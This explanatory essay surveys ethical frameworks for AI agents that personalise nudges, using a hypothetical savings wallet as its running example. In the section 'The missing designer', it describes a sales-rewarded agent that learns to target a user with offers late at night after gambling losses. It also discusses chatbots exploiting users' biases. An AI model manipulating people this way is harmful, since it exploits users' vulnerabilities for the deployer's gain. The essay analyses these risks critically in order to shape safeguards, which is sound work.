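# Ethical guidelines for AI agents that nudge people: what they cover and where they are thin

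## What a nudge is and how software delivers one

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do while every option stays open and costs about the same as before. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and several governments have since set up teams to apply the idea, including the United Kingdom's Behavioural Insights Team. Most early nudges were letters, forms and shop layouts that somebody designed once and then left alone. Websites and apps now nudge too, and some use AI systems that pick a nudge for each user and adjust it based on what the user does next. Scholars, standards committees and lawmakers have begun to write ethical rules for such systems, borrowing much of their vocabulary from the older debate about nudging by people.

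### Nudges and their neighbours

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of "choice architecture" that alters behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Choice architecture is how options are arranged and presented to the person choosing, and whoever designs it is a choice architect. They add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid, so placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria counts as a nudge but banning junk food does not.

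The idea of a nudge rests on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people make most decisions quickly, using mental shortcuts (heuristics). Details of how a choice is presented can therefore affect what people choose, even when those details give them no reason to choose it.

The best-known nudge is the default, which is whatever a person gets by doing nothing. Sunstein (2014), in *Nudging*, puts defaults first in a list of ten important nudges and thinks they may well be the most effective. Organ donation is the standard example. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, cite a 2004 study in which around 98 to 99% of people remained donors in several European countries that count people as donors unless they object. They add that most other defaults in the literature have had smaller effects. How much nudges achieve on average is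 disputed, since effects are much weaker in unpublished trials by government nudge units than in published research.

Framing changes how facts are described without changing the facts. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). Ordering affects which options people notice. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung writes that search engine users are free to look through hundreds of thousands of results but in practice visit only those on the first page or two, so the ranking influences which results they click.

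Nudging is one of several kinds of influence. Suppose an employer wants its staff to save for retirement. Enrolling everyone automatically, with a simple way to opt out, is a nudge. A talk on what the pension will be worth at 65 is an argument, because it gives staff reasons to weigh for themselves. A bonus for joining is an incentive, and a compulsory deduction from wages is coercion. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) excludes incentives and coercion, stating that no subsidy, tax, fine or jail sentence is a nudge. Nudges are harder to separate from arguments, since Sunstein also counts warnings and calorie labels as nudges, and those work by informing people. Persuasion is broader than argument and includes any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone thinks or does by communicating with them.

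If the employer played on workers' fear of looking disloyal, many people would call it manipulation, meaning influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. Philosophers do not agree on a much more precise definition. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, identifies manipulation by its failure to respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. *Invisible Influence*, a 2019 conference paper by Daniel Susser, defines it as hidden influence on someone's decision-making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for definitions like Susser's, which is that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are hard to miss. The choice of definition matters in practice because an app that openly nags its users does not manipulate them under the hidden-influence view. There is also no consensus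 on which nudges count as manipulation, and the survival-rate example is contested.

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users against their own interests to benefit the provider. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein treats dark patterns as a threat because they can trick people into giving up time and money. Susser recounts a case that fits this definition. When a fitness app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the decline next to a list of healthy work habits, one of which was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

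A dark pattern can use the same devices as any other nudge, such as a default or an ordering, so writers disagree about whether to call it a nudge. Some reserve the word for influence that benefits the person. Mills and Sætra use it more neutrally, so that a vendor who steers a buyer towards a profitable product the buyer will not especially enjoy is also nudging. The neutral usage is more convenient for software because the technique can stay the same when the purpose changes.

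### From the speed hump to the hypernudge

Yeung's example of a fixed nudge is the speed hump. Drivers can still take it fast if they accept the jolt, and it slows all vehicles alike, including ambulances. But a speed hump may not be a nudge at all. Sunstein mentions speed bumps when describing what nudges are for, but Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, objects that ignoring one can damage the car or cause a collision, and suggests that a sign asking drivers to slow down might fit the definition better.

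A nudge such as a pre-ticked box works much the same way on a screen as on paper, but a screen is much easier to change. Mills and Sætra illustrate this with a restaurant menu. A printed menu is the same for everyone until the restaurant reprints it. A digital menu can switch automatically at 5 p.m. if the owner believes that evening customers need a different sort of nudge. In their last version, each customer sees a menu in an app. A deep-learning system, which finds patterns in large amounts of data, arranges the menu using what the company already knows about that customer, with the goal of long-term profit. Similarly, Susser imagines Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria with a different layout for every person who walks in. Susser says this would be difficult in a physical room but is commonplace online.

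*The Three Waves of Digital Nudging* (Beermann, 2025) calls the stages of digital nudging static, personalised and dynamic. A personalised nudge is one the choice architect picks to suit what is known or inferred about a particular person. An adaptive nudge, Beermann's dynamic stage, also changes over time based on how people respond.

Personalisation alone can be crude. Mills describes a study in which American high-school students applying for financial aid received text messages matched to their progress. The messages prompted students who had not begun the form to start it, prompted those partway through to finish it, and reminded those who had finished to check their supporting documents. This required only an automated texting system and a short script that read the status of each application. The messages went out periodically, and a student's message changed only when the student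 had made progress.

Google Maps does something similar much faster and with more data. It works out a new route when a driver ignores a suggested turn or when traffic builds up ahead. Facebook's News Feed is more elaborate. According to a 2015 account that Mills and Sætra cite, it picked around 300 of some 1,500 posts a day for the typical user, based on what it predicted the user would find most interesting.

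Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for this kind of nudging, which uses large amounts of data to personalise what people see and updates it continuously. Yeung describes feedback in three directions. The system adjusts the choices it offers a person in response to that person's behaviour and surroundings. It sends data back to the choice architect, who can store it and use it for other purposes. And it adjusts the choices it offers that person in response to trends across all users.

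Mills accepts that hypernudging exists but disputes how it has been described. A single instruction from a navigation app is an ordinary nudge, no stronger than a road sign, and the student-aid messages show that a nudge can be personal without being "hyper". Mills therefore defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. The sequence is the new element. A speed hump does nothing more to a driver who ignores it, but the app immediately gives another instruction and keeps doing so until the driver complies or turns it off. This definition helps show where to look, because an inspector who examined one message at a time could miss most of what such a system does.

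### The loop of a nudging agent

A nudging agent is an AI system that itself selects, times or words nudges. Mills and Sætra call it an "autonomous choice architect" and argue that software can fill this role because choice architecture is essentially selection. The architect selects a means of steering people, such as a default, a social norm or a change of framing, and then the outcome to steer them towards. In their account, people still invent the techniques, and the system chooses among them.

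The system also has to act on its choice. Mills and Sætra discuss a research tool that uses published research on changing health behaviour to predict how well an intervention will work. It predicted, for example, that goal-setting among care-home residents aged 68 to 79 would probably lead 5% of them to stop smoking for at least three months. Mills and Sætra do not count the tool as fully autonomous because somebody else must decide whether to set the goals and must carry out the plan.

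A fictional electronic wallet shows the difference. *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents* (Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov, July 2024) uses it to try out a set of ethical principles and questions. The wallet rounds up each payment and puts the extra money into a separate savings account, as some real apps do. An AI component estimates the chances of gain and loss on financial products and recommends the ones that suit the user.

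The wallet's rounding feature, on its own, is a fixed default. A user buys a coffee for €3.40, the wallet takes €4.00, and 60 cents go into savings. The same rule applies to every user, every day, until the user switches it off. The money still belongs to the user, so incentives hardly change, and the nudge relies on people leaving the setting unchanged.

An adaptive nudge runs in a loop that begins with data about the person. Nallur and colleagues list what a smartphone can supply: how often its owner checks social media, how long they take to answer a message, which kinds of website they visit, what mood their typed text suggests, and where they travel and shop. A digital wallet would add their payment history, including when they get paid and how much money they have left the week before.

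The deployer then sets the agent's goal by choosing a measured result for it to increase, which engineers call the reward. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent in front of people, often a different company from the developer of the underlying model. For the wallet, the reward might be euros saved per month, the number of financial products sold or the number of times users open the app, and the same software would behave quite differently under each.

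The agent then chooses a nudge. It could round up to the next five euros instead of the next euro, mention how much similar customers save, describe a missed month as a loss, or move one investment fund to the top of the list. It has little data on a new user, so it can start with whatever worked on people with a similar profile. Delivery includes the timing and place as well as the content. For example, the nudge could be a notification on the evening of payday or a button already selected on the payment screen.

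The user accepts, declines, switches notifications off or does nothing, and the agent records the response. In the last step, the agent updates its estimates. For this, Nallur and colleagues have in mind reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes a system favour the actions that earned it reward. The next round starts from the revised estimates. After a few months, two people who installed the same wallet on the same day might save at different rates, get their messages at different hours and see different products at the top of the list, although no employee decided that they should.

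How well this works for any one person is less certain than the description may suggest. Nallur and colleagues write that a phone can determine "with a high degree of accuracy" which nudge will work on its owner, but their position paper reports no measurement of that accuracy. They also concede that the field has no fixed method for identifying an individual's biases. The loop can work without one, because it only has to register that a message sent on Friday evening led to a deposit, and it can then repeat the message without identifying why it worked.

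A chatbot or voice assistant can do the same through conversation, without a graphical interface. Nallur and colleagues observe that such an agent could adjust its speed and its responses to play on a user's biases. They cite early attempts to detect cognitive biases through conversation, and an early experiment that used conversational agents and social robots to try nudges on children at a primary school.

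In a conversation, the choice architecture consists of sentences. If the wallet had a chat assistant and a user asked it what to do with €200, the product it named first would gain an advantage from the order. Its description of the risk would be a frame, and an offer to go ahead unless the user objected would be a default. The assistant's data would come from what the user had typed, and the user's response to the nudge would be the next message, which may arrive within seconds. Mills and Sætra wrote in 2022 that the techniques still had to come from a human designer. A language model doesn't have that limit, because it can write a new nudge for each person and each turn of the conversation.

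## Do nudging machines need ethical rules of their own?

Most ethical rules for nudging were written for people who design nudges, such as civil servants, consultants and product teams, and who were expected to stop and think before acting. An AI agent doesn't do this unless somebody builds that step in.

### Rules for human nudgers

Sunstein (2026), in *Ethical Nudging*, judges nudges by three values: welfare (how well people's lives go), autonomy (their ability to run their own lives) and dignity (their standing as adults who deserve respect). A nudge deserves support if it promotes at least one of the three and undermines none. These values can also be reasons to nudge people rather than leave them alone, and Sunstein argues that ethics requires a good deal of nudging. For example, welfare is a reason to send a reminder that would spare someone a late fee, and autonomy can be a reason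 to set a sensible default, which frees a person's limited attention for decisions they care about more. But Sunstein sees a risk that some nudges amount to manipulation, and gives dark patterns as the example.

Sunstein and Lucia Reisch's "bill of rights for nudging" (2019) is more specific, with six rules for public officials. Officials must pursue legitimate ends, and their nudges must respect individual rights, fit people's values and interests, be transparent, and not manipulate people. Nudges also should not take things from people and give them to others without explicit consent. *Ethical Challenges and Frameworks for Behavioural Public Policies*, a 2021 briefing on eight such frameworks from the University of Birmingham and the University of Bielefeld, explains some of the reasoning. For instance, a ballot paper laid out to favour the incumbent violates voters' rights even though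 they can still choose any candidate. The consent rule came from surveys in which people widely disapproved of default charitable donations and default organ donation. Sunstein and Reisch advise caution with this rule, since people are also made to pay taxes and do military service without their consent. Under the rule, a digital wallet could round up payments and put the difference into the user's own savings, but it would need the user's agreement before sending that money to charity.

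*Nudge FORGOOD* (Lades and Delaney, 2020) condensed the academic debate into a checklist that busy officials could remember. The name echoes "Nudge for Good", which Thaler writes when signing copies of *Nudge*. *Businesses FORGOOD* (Gillard and Ho) later adapted the checklist's questions for companies and tried them on a hypothetical savings app.

| Letter | Lades and Delaney's question | Gillard and Ho's answer for the savings app |
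|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the nudge shift gains and losses between people in unwanted ways? | It helps customers reach their own goals |
| Openness | Is it open, or hidden and manipulative? | Customers set the parameters themselves |
| Respect | Does it respect autonomy, dignity, freedom of choice and privacy? | Customers consent freely, but the app needs privacy protocols |
| Goals | Does it serve good and legitimate goals? | Customers save more, the company grows and regulators see more public saving |
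| Opinions | Do people accept both the aim and the method? | It would survive exposure on a newspaper's front page |
| Options | Is there a better policy? | Fixed transfers or reminders might work better, so cost both and let customers choose |
| Delegation | Does the nudger have the right and the ability to nudge? | The company has the technical ability and can apply for regulatory approval |

Gillard and Ho ask for further safeguards only under Respect and Options. Some of their answers are lenient. In the answer on goals, they treat the company's growth and the customers' savings as if they could not conflict, although the same white paper warns that companies nudge for profit, which can create a conflict of interest. The answer on openness works because customers choose the settings, and they would need to rewrite it if the app began to choose them.

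The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed its *Good Practice Principles for Ethical Behavioural Science in Public Policy* (2022) with the French government for officials and the behavioural scientists who work with them. The 13 principles cover a whole project in four stages, from deciding whether a nudge suits the problem to putting it into general use. Officials should set out why the change would improve public welfare and involve the people it affects. The OECD asks them whether they would be comfortable with every step being as publicly observable as possible. Before a trial, they should pre-register it by putting the research questions, hypotheses and methods on record. Afterwards, they should share the results, including disappointing ones. The OECD warns that following the guide does not automatically make an intervention ethical, and it offers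 no ready-made answer when ethics and efficiency conflict.

These frameworks name many values, but academic writers have not given them equal attention. *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges*, a scoping review by Shang, Xiong and colleagues from November 2025, mapped the issues raised in writing on the subject. The review began with 553 records and kept 23 studies, most of them conceptual. Autonomy was discussed in 22 of the studies, informed consent and transparency in four, fairness in two, and the risk of harm in one.

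The counts are rough. Eight of the 23 works date from before 2013, although the review gives its range as 2013 to 2023. The categories also overlap, since an objection that hidden nudges violate autonomy is also about transparency. The review measures what authors chose to write about, so it can't show how often nudges harm patients or treat them unfairly. It also has little bearing on machines because, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge, studies from before 2020 gave AI-mediated nudges too little attention. Still, anyone who adapts this literature to nudging agents will find many arguments about autonomy and far fewer about who loses out.

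### What changes when the nudge adapts

The older frameworks fit a letter from the tax office well. An official drafts it, colleagues can review it before it goes out, everyone in the trial group gets the same text, and a journalist can print it. An adaptive wallet differs from the letter in each of these ways, though sometimes only partly.

The wallet company's agent drafted a message about missed savings and sent it to one user at nine on a Friday evening, without anyone at the company deciding to send it. But people chose the agent's reward, the data it could use and the kinds of nudge it could try, so they can still answer the Delegation questions about competence and conflicts of interest.

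Openness is harder. Lades and Delaney discuss a demanding version, "token transparency", in which a watchful person could in principle spot the nudge and its influence. To meet this standard, they write, nudgers need some idea of why the nudge works, and many human nudgers are satisfied with knowing that it works. The wallet's agent doesn't need to know why either, so the company may have nothing to disclose except that the message raised deposits.

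Advance review also becomes much less effective. Lades and Delaney built FORGOOD to evaluate "a single nudge" and suggest using it in meetings where a team imagines, before launch, what could go wrong. They leave out how several nudges interact. In the wallet, a payday message, a reordered list of funds and a remark about other savers all act on the same person, and the mix of nudges changes after each response. A checklist for single nudges does not cover the sequence of nudges that Mills emphasised.

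A company could still pre-register a trial that compares the whole wallet with an ordinary savings account, but not each message. The OECD also tells officials to monitor risks throughout a project and to look for new ethical problems when they adapt an intervention to a new setting. That advice suits the wallet better than any of the design-stage advice does, but the OECD had in mind a team that adapts its work occasionally, and the wallet adapts daily.

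Uniformity was never a firm assumption, as the student-aid messages showed, and it was also a source of unfairness. Lades and Delaney point out that automatic pension enrolment suits some households, while others might do better to spend the money on education or health. A tailored default could in principle suit both, but tailoring makes fairness harder to check. Under a uniform scheme, everyone receives the same nudge, even if poorer users save less. When poorer users of the wallet save less, the agent may have been sending them different messages, so a reviewer has to compare the nudges each group received as well as the results.

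In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) thinks that public inspection suffers most. He imagines warning labels about sugar that one person sees and another does not, so the two have no shared experience from which to start a political argument about the labels. If everyone gets different nudges, all they may have in common is a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which Koralus expects to be as useless as a cookie banner. But software can keep a record of every nudge it sends, so an investigator with access could learn more about the wallet's nudges than about a salesperson's conversations with customers. The public would still depend on whoever holds the records to release them.

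### The case for relying on the old rules

Every choice comes arranged in some way. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein writes that even nature and the weather nudge, so it is pointless to object to choice architecture in general, though people can reasonably object to particular nudges. The wallet has to list some fund first and round up by some amount, even if that amount is zero. If the company removed the AI, users would still face an order and a default, which might serve nobody well.

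On this view, special rules for machines would be misdirected, because a nudge's effect on welfare, autonomy and dignity does not depend on what selected it. Sunstein wants ethical abstractions tested against concrete practices. A pre-ticked box that costs a user €20 a month does the same damage whether a designer or a learning system put it there.

Koralus disputes the first step. Choices always come in some form, but that doesn't make nudges inevitable, just as the existence of old cities doesn't make urban planning inevitable, since many of them grew gradually without a planner. Koralus adds that many ways of presenting a choice lead to about the same result, that researchers have had to work hard to find framing effects of any size, and that experience weakens some of them. Sunstein also doubts that acting and failing to act really differ morally. Koralus replies that a liberal government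 has to draw that line because it must leave many things alone.

The reply refutes any claim that wallets may nudge however they like because they can't avoid nudging. Listing a fund first because of alphabetical order is different from putting it first after learning what this user tends to buy. Strong framing effects are rare, but that is less reassuring when an agent can try thousands of variations and keep the few that work.

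Sunstein would still reject nudges with illicit ends or manipulative methods, even if nudging in general is inevitable. Identifying them requires someone to look at each case. An ethics board can examine one tax letter, but no board could read every message from a wallet that nudges a million users once a day. The old values can still supply the standard, but somebody has to work out how to apply them to the process that produces the nudges.

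### The missing designer

Besides volume, another reason to want separate guidance is that there may be nobody who can explain an adaptive agent's nudge. A human nudger has an aim in mind, considers alternatives and can give reasons. But suppose the wallet's reward is the number of investment products it sells, and the agent learns that one user tends to buy late at night after losing money on a betting site. It starts sending offers at that hour. No employee wrote or foresaw a rule about gambling losses. A product manager would probably have rejected the idea, but nobody had proposed it.

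Ethical guidance that consists of questions for the person who designs a nudge misses this case. Nobody behaved badly in the way that the bill of rights or FORGOOD anticipates, but the user still received something close to a textbook dark pattern. The software made the selection for which the checklists hold a person accountable.

The argument is weaker as a claim that nobody is responsible. A sales manager who chooses to pay staff on commission does not write their pitches, but can expect some staff to press customers too hard. The wallet company likewise chose to reward sales, left betting payments in the data and allowed messages at midnight. It could have foreseen this kind of nudge, if not the particular one, so it is ethically responsible, though legal liability is a separate matter.

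The missing designer is therefore a good reason to extend the existing frameworks, but not to replace them. The midnight offers fail Sunstein's three tests regardless of who or what designed them. But the checklists lack questions about the decisions people do make when they build an agent: what it should pursue, what it may know, what it may try and when it must stop. Human nudgers settle much of this by ordinary judgement, so FORGOOD had less need to spell it out.

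Koralus argues that a government would give up sovereignty, perhaps dramatically, and further threaten democratic accountability if it let a central system design its own nudges using a model of the world and a set of values that the system updated by itself. The argument is weaker for a commercial wallet, which its users can delete.

### Teaching and asking instead of nudging

Some behavioural scientists would rather improve people's own decisions than steer them. They favour "boosts", which build a skill, add to someone's knowledge or give them a better tool for deciding. Lades and Delaney list boosts among the alternatives to consider under Options. For example, a wallet could show a user how to compare the fees on two funds, and the user could later apply that skill to a mortgage. The University of Birmingham recommends boosts and "nudge plus", which combines a nudge with a prompt to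 reflect on it, as transparent ways of changing behaviour.

Koralus's proposal goes further. It starts from a dilemma in which people who refuse AI help may find modern life too complicated to manage, while people who accept it may end up living by somebody else's priorities. Nudging deals with the complexity, but Koralus objects that it can leave people less able to learn. In the example of pensions, many employees for much of the twentieth century could accept their employer's pension without much thought, until reforms made that a bad habit. Automatic enrolment lets people go back to not thinking about it, which works until conditions change again.

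As an alternative, Koralus wants AI agents to work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the important questions without pushing them towards the tutor's own answers. The aim is "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which considering further questions from an appropriate range would not change a person's judgement. Koralus gives the example of a food delivery app. A customer in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after careful thought. Then the app displays a large banner about what is popular in the area, without removing any options. The customer worries about missing out and orders the popular choice instead, although popularity would not have mattered to them on reflection.

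In the wallet, such a tutor might ask what the savings are for, or whether the user could still pay to fix a broken boiler after locking the money away. Koralus would also require strong privacy, user control, and a market where people could choose between competing agents.

Koralus concedes that questions can manipulate too, since "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher", and so requires the system itself to seek the truth. That is a demanding condition for a commercial product. A wallet could display the question "How would your family cope if you lost your job?" just before it offered insurance. If it were rewarded for sales, it would learn which questions lead to purchases, and it would be nudging again through its questions. Replacing nudges with questions therefore does not remove the need for rules about what the agent pursues.

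Lades and Delaney give another reason for doubt. Requiring people to make active decisions about money can help those with attention to spare but hurt those preoccupied with making ends meet, for whom a simple form or a good default may be fairer. Koralus has a partial answer. People don't need to question everything, the agent should keep the mental burden low, and a habit or default is acceptable if the resulting choice would survive reflection. But Koralus outlines design features and reports no trial of a working system, so we don't know whether software could judge this for an exhausted user. Boosts and questions look like good additions to the wallet, but a ban on defaults could take help away from the people who most need it.

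### Whether detailed rules would come too early

Rules also have drawbacks. If Sunstein is right that welfare often requires nudging, a rule that delays a useful nudge does harm, for example when a warning that would have prevented an overdraft never arrives. Lades and Delaney kept FORGOOD voluntary and short, partly to avoid bureaucratic delay and partly because they expected officials to ignore anything complicated. Gillard and Ho prefer broad principles to detailed prescriptions for companies, arguing that principles can adapt while legislation may fall behind. They recognise that an ethical review takes time and money, and that telling people about a nudge might weaken it, though the evidence on this is inconclusive. A 2015 experiment that Lades and Delaney cite did not find that telling people about a default weakened its effect.

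The case for waiting has some merit for nudging agents. A rule about the wording of notifications would do little once the wallet became a voice assistant, and a rule requiring human approval of every message would in effect ban the technology, including the overdraft warnings.

The case for relying on voluntary principles is weak, however. The briefing from the University of Birmingham and University of Bielefeld found that the eight frameworks mostly list points for practitioners to consider and hardly cover what happens if they don't. It describes how Jon Jachimowicz, a behavioural scientist, objected to a multinational company's plans for using data. The plans were legal but would have failed basic university ethics rules. With no guidelines to cite, Jachimowicz had only a professional opinion to set against a vice president's. Even a short, imperfect written standard would have helped.

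Some rules would also age more slowly than others. A requirement that a named person approve an agent's reward before launch, or that users be able to switch the nudging off, would apply equally to a payment screen and a voice assistant. Detailed rules for nudging agents are more likely to become outdated, so they could carry a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses unless someone renews it. According to the briefing, Fabbri and Faure proposed sunset clauses in 2018 as part of a "constitution" for behavioural policy, though they were writing about policy made by people.

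## Principles and checklists written for nudging agents

A few researchers and professional bodies have written ethical guidance for machines that nudge. The most detailed is the 2024 position paper by Nallur and colleagues that introduced the electronic wallet. All three authors belong to the working group on IEEE P7008, a planned technical standard for ethical nudging, but they wrote the paper in their own names. They want the makers of a nudging agent to work through a series of questions about risk, backed by four principles and seven properties that every nudge should have.

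### Relationships first

Engineers who try to build ethics into a machine often pick a general theory, such as utilitarianism, and check whether the machine behaves acceptably by its standards. Nallur and colleagues leave the choice of theory open and start with relationships instead. Before designing or deploying a nudging agent, its makers should answer four questions:

1. Which relationships is the agent part of, and how does the success or failure of a nudge affect each person involved?
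2. What do those people want from each relationship?
3. What must the agent do to preserve each relationship when it influences a decision?
4. How does the agent communicate its own checks and balances?

Starting with relationships means also considering people who never open the app. If the wallet locks away a parent's money, for example, the children may not have enough either.

The four principles are beneficence, autonomy, justice or fairness, and transparency. Beneficence requires the makers to show that a nudge brings the person a distinct and measurable benefit, not just that it avoids harm. Autonomy requires that people can always avoid or refuse a nudge and that the system does not penalise them for it. Justice makes the people behind the system answerable for unfair outcomes whatever technique they use, because a system that learns from data may pick up statistical biases. Transparency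 requires the nudging to be visible to the user and to anyone acting as the user's guardian. Nallur and colleagues think transparency has little downside, citing *The Nudge Puzzle* (Zimmermann and Renaud, 2021), which found that adding information to a nudge does not necessarily weaken it.

Beneficence is a demanding standard for a commercial product. A wallet that moved users from one decent savings account to an equally good one would not meet it, even if no one lost money. But Nallur and colleagues do not say who should measure the benefit, over what period or against what alternative. For example, a user may add €40 to their savings by running up an extra €40 overdraft, and both amounts are measurable.

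The seven properties are more specific. The right-hand column below gives one way for the wallet company to meet each of them.

| Property | What Nallur and colleagues require | A version for the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | People can sidestep the nudge without effort | "Not now" is as large and as close as "Save" |
| Informed consent | People know about the nudge and can give, refuse or withdraw consent | AI nudging has its own switch, outside the general terms |
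| No economic incentives | Accepting earns no reward, and refusing costs nothing, including extra effort | No bonus interest on the suggested fund, and no extra screens for declining it |
| Earlier options kept | The nudge removes nothing that was there before | Every fund and the ordinary account stay available |
| Nudge for good | No intentional harm, and people can avoid a harmful nudge without losing the service | Payments still work with rounding switched off |
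| Monitoring | The architect watches continuously for unexpected outcomes | Staff track overdrafts and complaints as well as deposits |
| Feedback | People can review the choices they have been making | A monthly statement shows which suggestions the user accepted |

Several of these properties restate Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge. Monitoring and feedback matter more for an agent that keeps changing after launch. The monthly statement would also give users part of the record the agent already has of how they respond to it.

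### The wallet from planning to launch

Nallur and colleagues divide their more detailed questions among the requirements-gathering, design, and deployment phases. They offer sample answers about who is involved and leave the company to answer most of the rest.

The company first lists the wallet's relationships. In the sample answer, users care about their autonomy and financial safety, their dependants put financial safety first, and the designers and deployers worry that a malfunction would damage their reputation. The answer leaves out revenue. If a fund provider pays the company a commission on each sale, the provider also has a stake, and its interests can conflict with the user's even when the wallet works as planned.

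The company must then say where the wallet nudges users, which bias it targets at each point and how this affects the relationships. Rounding up at the till relies on people not changing a default setting. The suggested €50 a month on the savings screen acts as an anchor, a starting figure from which people tend to adjust too little. A payday message can frame a missed month as a loss. A story about a burst boiler, shown just before an insurance offer, would exploit the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by examples that come easily to mind. Writing this down could expose problems early. The boiler story would be hard to defend, and a couple who pay their rent from the same account might come up short because one of them accepted the suggested €50.

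The last question about requirements is how the wallet will communicate its commitment to the four principles. An opening screen could state what the company has set the agent to increase, whether the company earns commission and where to switch the nudging off.

In the design phase, Nallur and colleagues want choice, informed consent and feedback for everyone in the relationships, not just the user. For a joint account, the company might have to ask both partners before rounding begins and send both the monthly statement. It must also decide how people will tell the agent their preferences. A user could forbid investment offers after 9 p.m. or limit the wallet to two messages a week. Such limits would address the paper's concern that persistent prompting could become harassment. Nallur and colleagues also ask who sets the acceptable level of risk for users who know little about finance.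 The wallet could recommend only low-risk products until a user has read a short explanation and chosen otherwise. For monitoring, the company could suspend any type of message that coincides with a rise in overdrafts among its recipients.

For deployment, Nallur and colleagues compare a nudge to a drug. All drugs can do harm as well as good, and a doctor weighs the two for each patient. The wallet company has far more users than a doctor has patients, gets little direct feedback from them and may learn about harm too late to correct it. Nallur and colleagues leave open whether a nudge's benefits must be so large that withholding it would itself be harmful, or whether a modest benefit is enough when the possible harm is mild. The lower standard seems adequate for rounding, because users can move the money back, but too weak for an investment that locks money away for ten years.

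A large launch also creates new relationships. If a bank offers the wallet under its own brand, a customer who gets an unwelcome offer at midnight will complain to the bank's call centre, whose staff may never have met the engineers. Nallur and colleagues want everyone in such a chain to be able to pass feedback to the design team promptly and in full.

The remaining deployment questions concern trade-offs between values, and which values are most at risk when feedback is slow or missing. Nallur and colleagues accept a less efficient nudge if it gives people more choice, and fewer nudges if that makes monitoring easier. In the wallet, slow feedback mainly threatens financial safety. The agent registers a deposit within seconds, but the user may not find out for years whether the fund was suitable. The company could therefore launch with rounding alone and add long-term products once it can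 check how they turn out.

### Consent, foresight and goals

Nallur and colleagues require that people can withdraw consent, but earlier in the paper they write that when an agent adapts by itself, the user "lacks the agency to withdraw consent". The two statements are compatible if the earlier one describes a danger that designers must remove, but they do not explain how designers would do so. When they describe the wallet, they ask whether someone who consented once, perhaps through a default, can withdraw that consent, and how that person would know.

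Users can easily turn off notifications, but the wallet still has to list its funds in some order, and the agent has already learned which order works on each user. To withdraw consent in any useful sense, a user would need a switch that restores a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and stops the agent from using what it has learned about them. Engineers could build this switch, and a rule that specified it would resolve much of the conflict.

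A harder problem is that the method relies on makers to foresee the risks and state them, along with the intended benefits and the remedies. The paper lists some general risks of nudging: it can provoke resistance and backfire, treat adults like children, or make people distrust whoever arranged the choice. But Nallur and colleagues concede that an agent's adaptation may make a systematic analysis of possible harms impossible or impractical. The question about biases may also be hard to answer, because nobody may know why the message an agent has settled on works.

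The exercise is still useful, because the company could list selling to people in distress among the risks. But Nallur and colleagues also want even an autonomously adapting system to ensure that someone has evaluated any nudge it delivers for its benefit to the person. There are too many messages for that, so the company would have to rely mostly on monitoring after launch, and they say little about what to measure or when to stop the agent.

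Nallur and colleagues also exclude systems that choose their own goals, which they consider a matter for the far future. They argue that people still give current systems substantial direction, and that an agent will be trustworthy if the ethical framework behind it is. The exclusion is reasonable for a wallet whose company sets the reward, but an agent can choose intermediate targets without choosing its final goal, as the one that learned to sell at midnight did. A wallet built on a language model and told to "improve customers' finances" would also have to decide what counts as an improvement. A trustworthy framework doesn't guarantee a trustworthy agent, because a company could answer every question honestly and still launch the wallet that made the midnight offers.

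The paper responds to some of this. It favors questions over fixed rules because nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do next, and questions stay usable when the technology or the field of use changes and fixed rules no longer fit. It does not claim that the questions guarantee a good result for everyone. It describes being ethical as a continuing negotiation that must pay particular attention to the weaker side.

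That is a good defence of using questions to find problems, but a less convincing one of using them as a safeguard, since a company can be satisfied with its own weak answers, as Gillard and Ho's lenient answers about a savings app showed. Nallur and colleagues don't name anyone outside the project who should read the answers. The seven properties help here because they are effectively rules. A company that made them conditions for launch would get more out of the proposal than one that only discussed the questions.

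### Whose benefit counts

Karen Renaud, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on similar guidance before. *Ethical guidelines for nudging in information security & privacy* (2018), which she wrote with Verena Zimmermann, draws general principles from the literature on nudging and applies them to computer security and privacy. They had also tried out a nudge towards stronger passwords, which they describe in *Guidelines for ethical nudging in password authentication* (2018).

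*Persuasion Meets AI* (Díaz Ferreyra, Aïmeur and colleagues, 2020) summarises the security guidelines as checklists that designers can use to test a nudge for justice, beneficence and respect. Respect includes keeping all the original options, so a phone may discourage its owner from installing an app that collects too much personal data but must still allow the installation. Under beneficence, a nudge should favour the user's welfare and must not put a choice that benefits the designer ahead of one that benefits the user.

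This rule settles a case that the 2024 principles leave open. Suppose the wallet can recommend two funds, and the one with higher fees pays the company a commission. Either is better for the user than not saving, so a nudge towards the expensive fund still brings a measurable benefit. Renaud and Zimmermann's rule would exclude that nudge because the cheaper fund serves the user better. However, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that the privacy nudges in the literature of the time mostly treated everyone alike. They add that when AI personalises a nudge, people should be able to inspect the system's model of the user and how it adapts, so they can spot unfair or inaccurate treatment.

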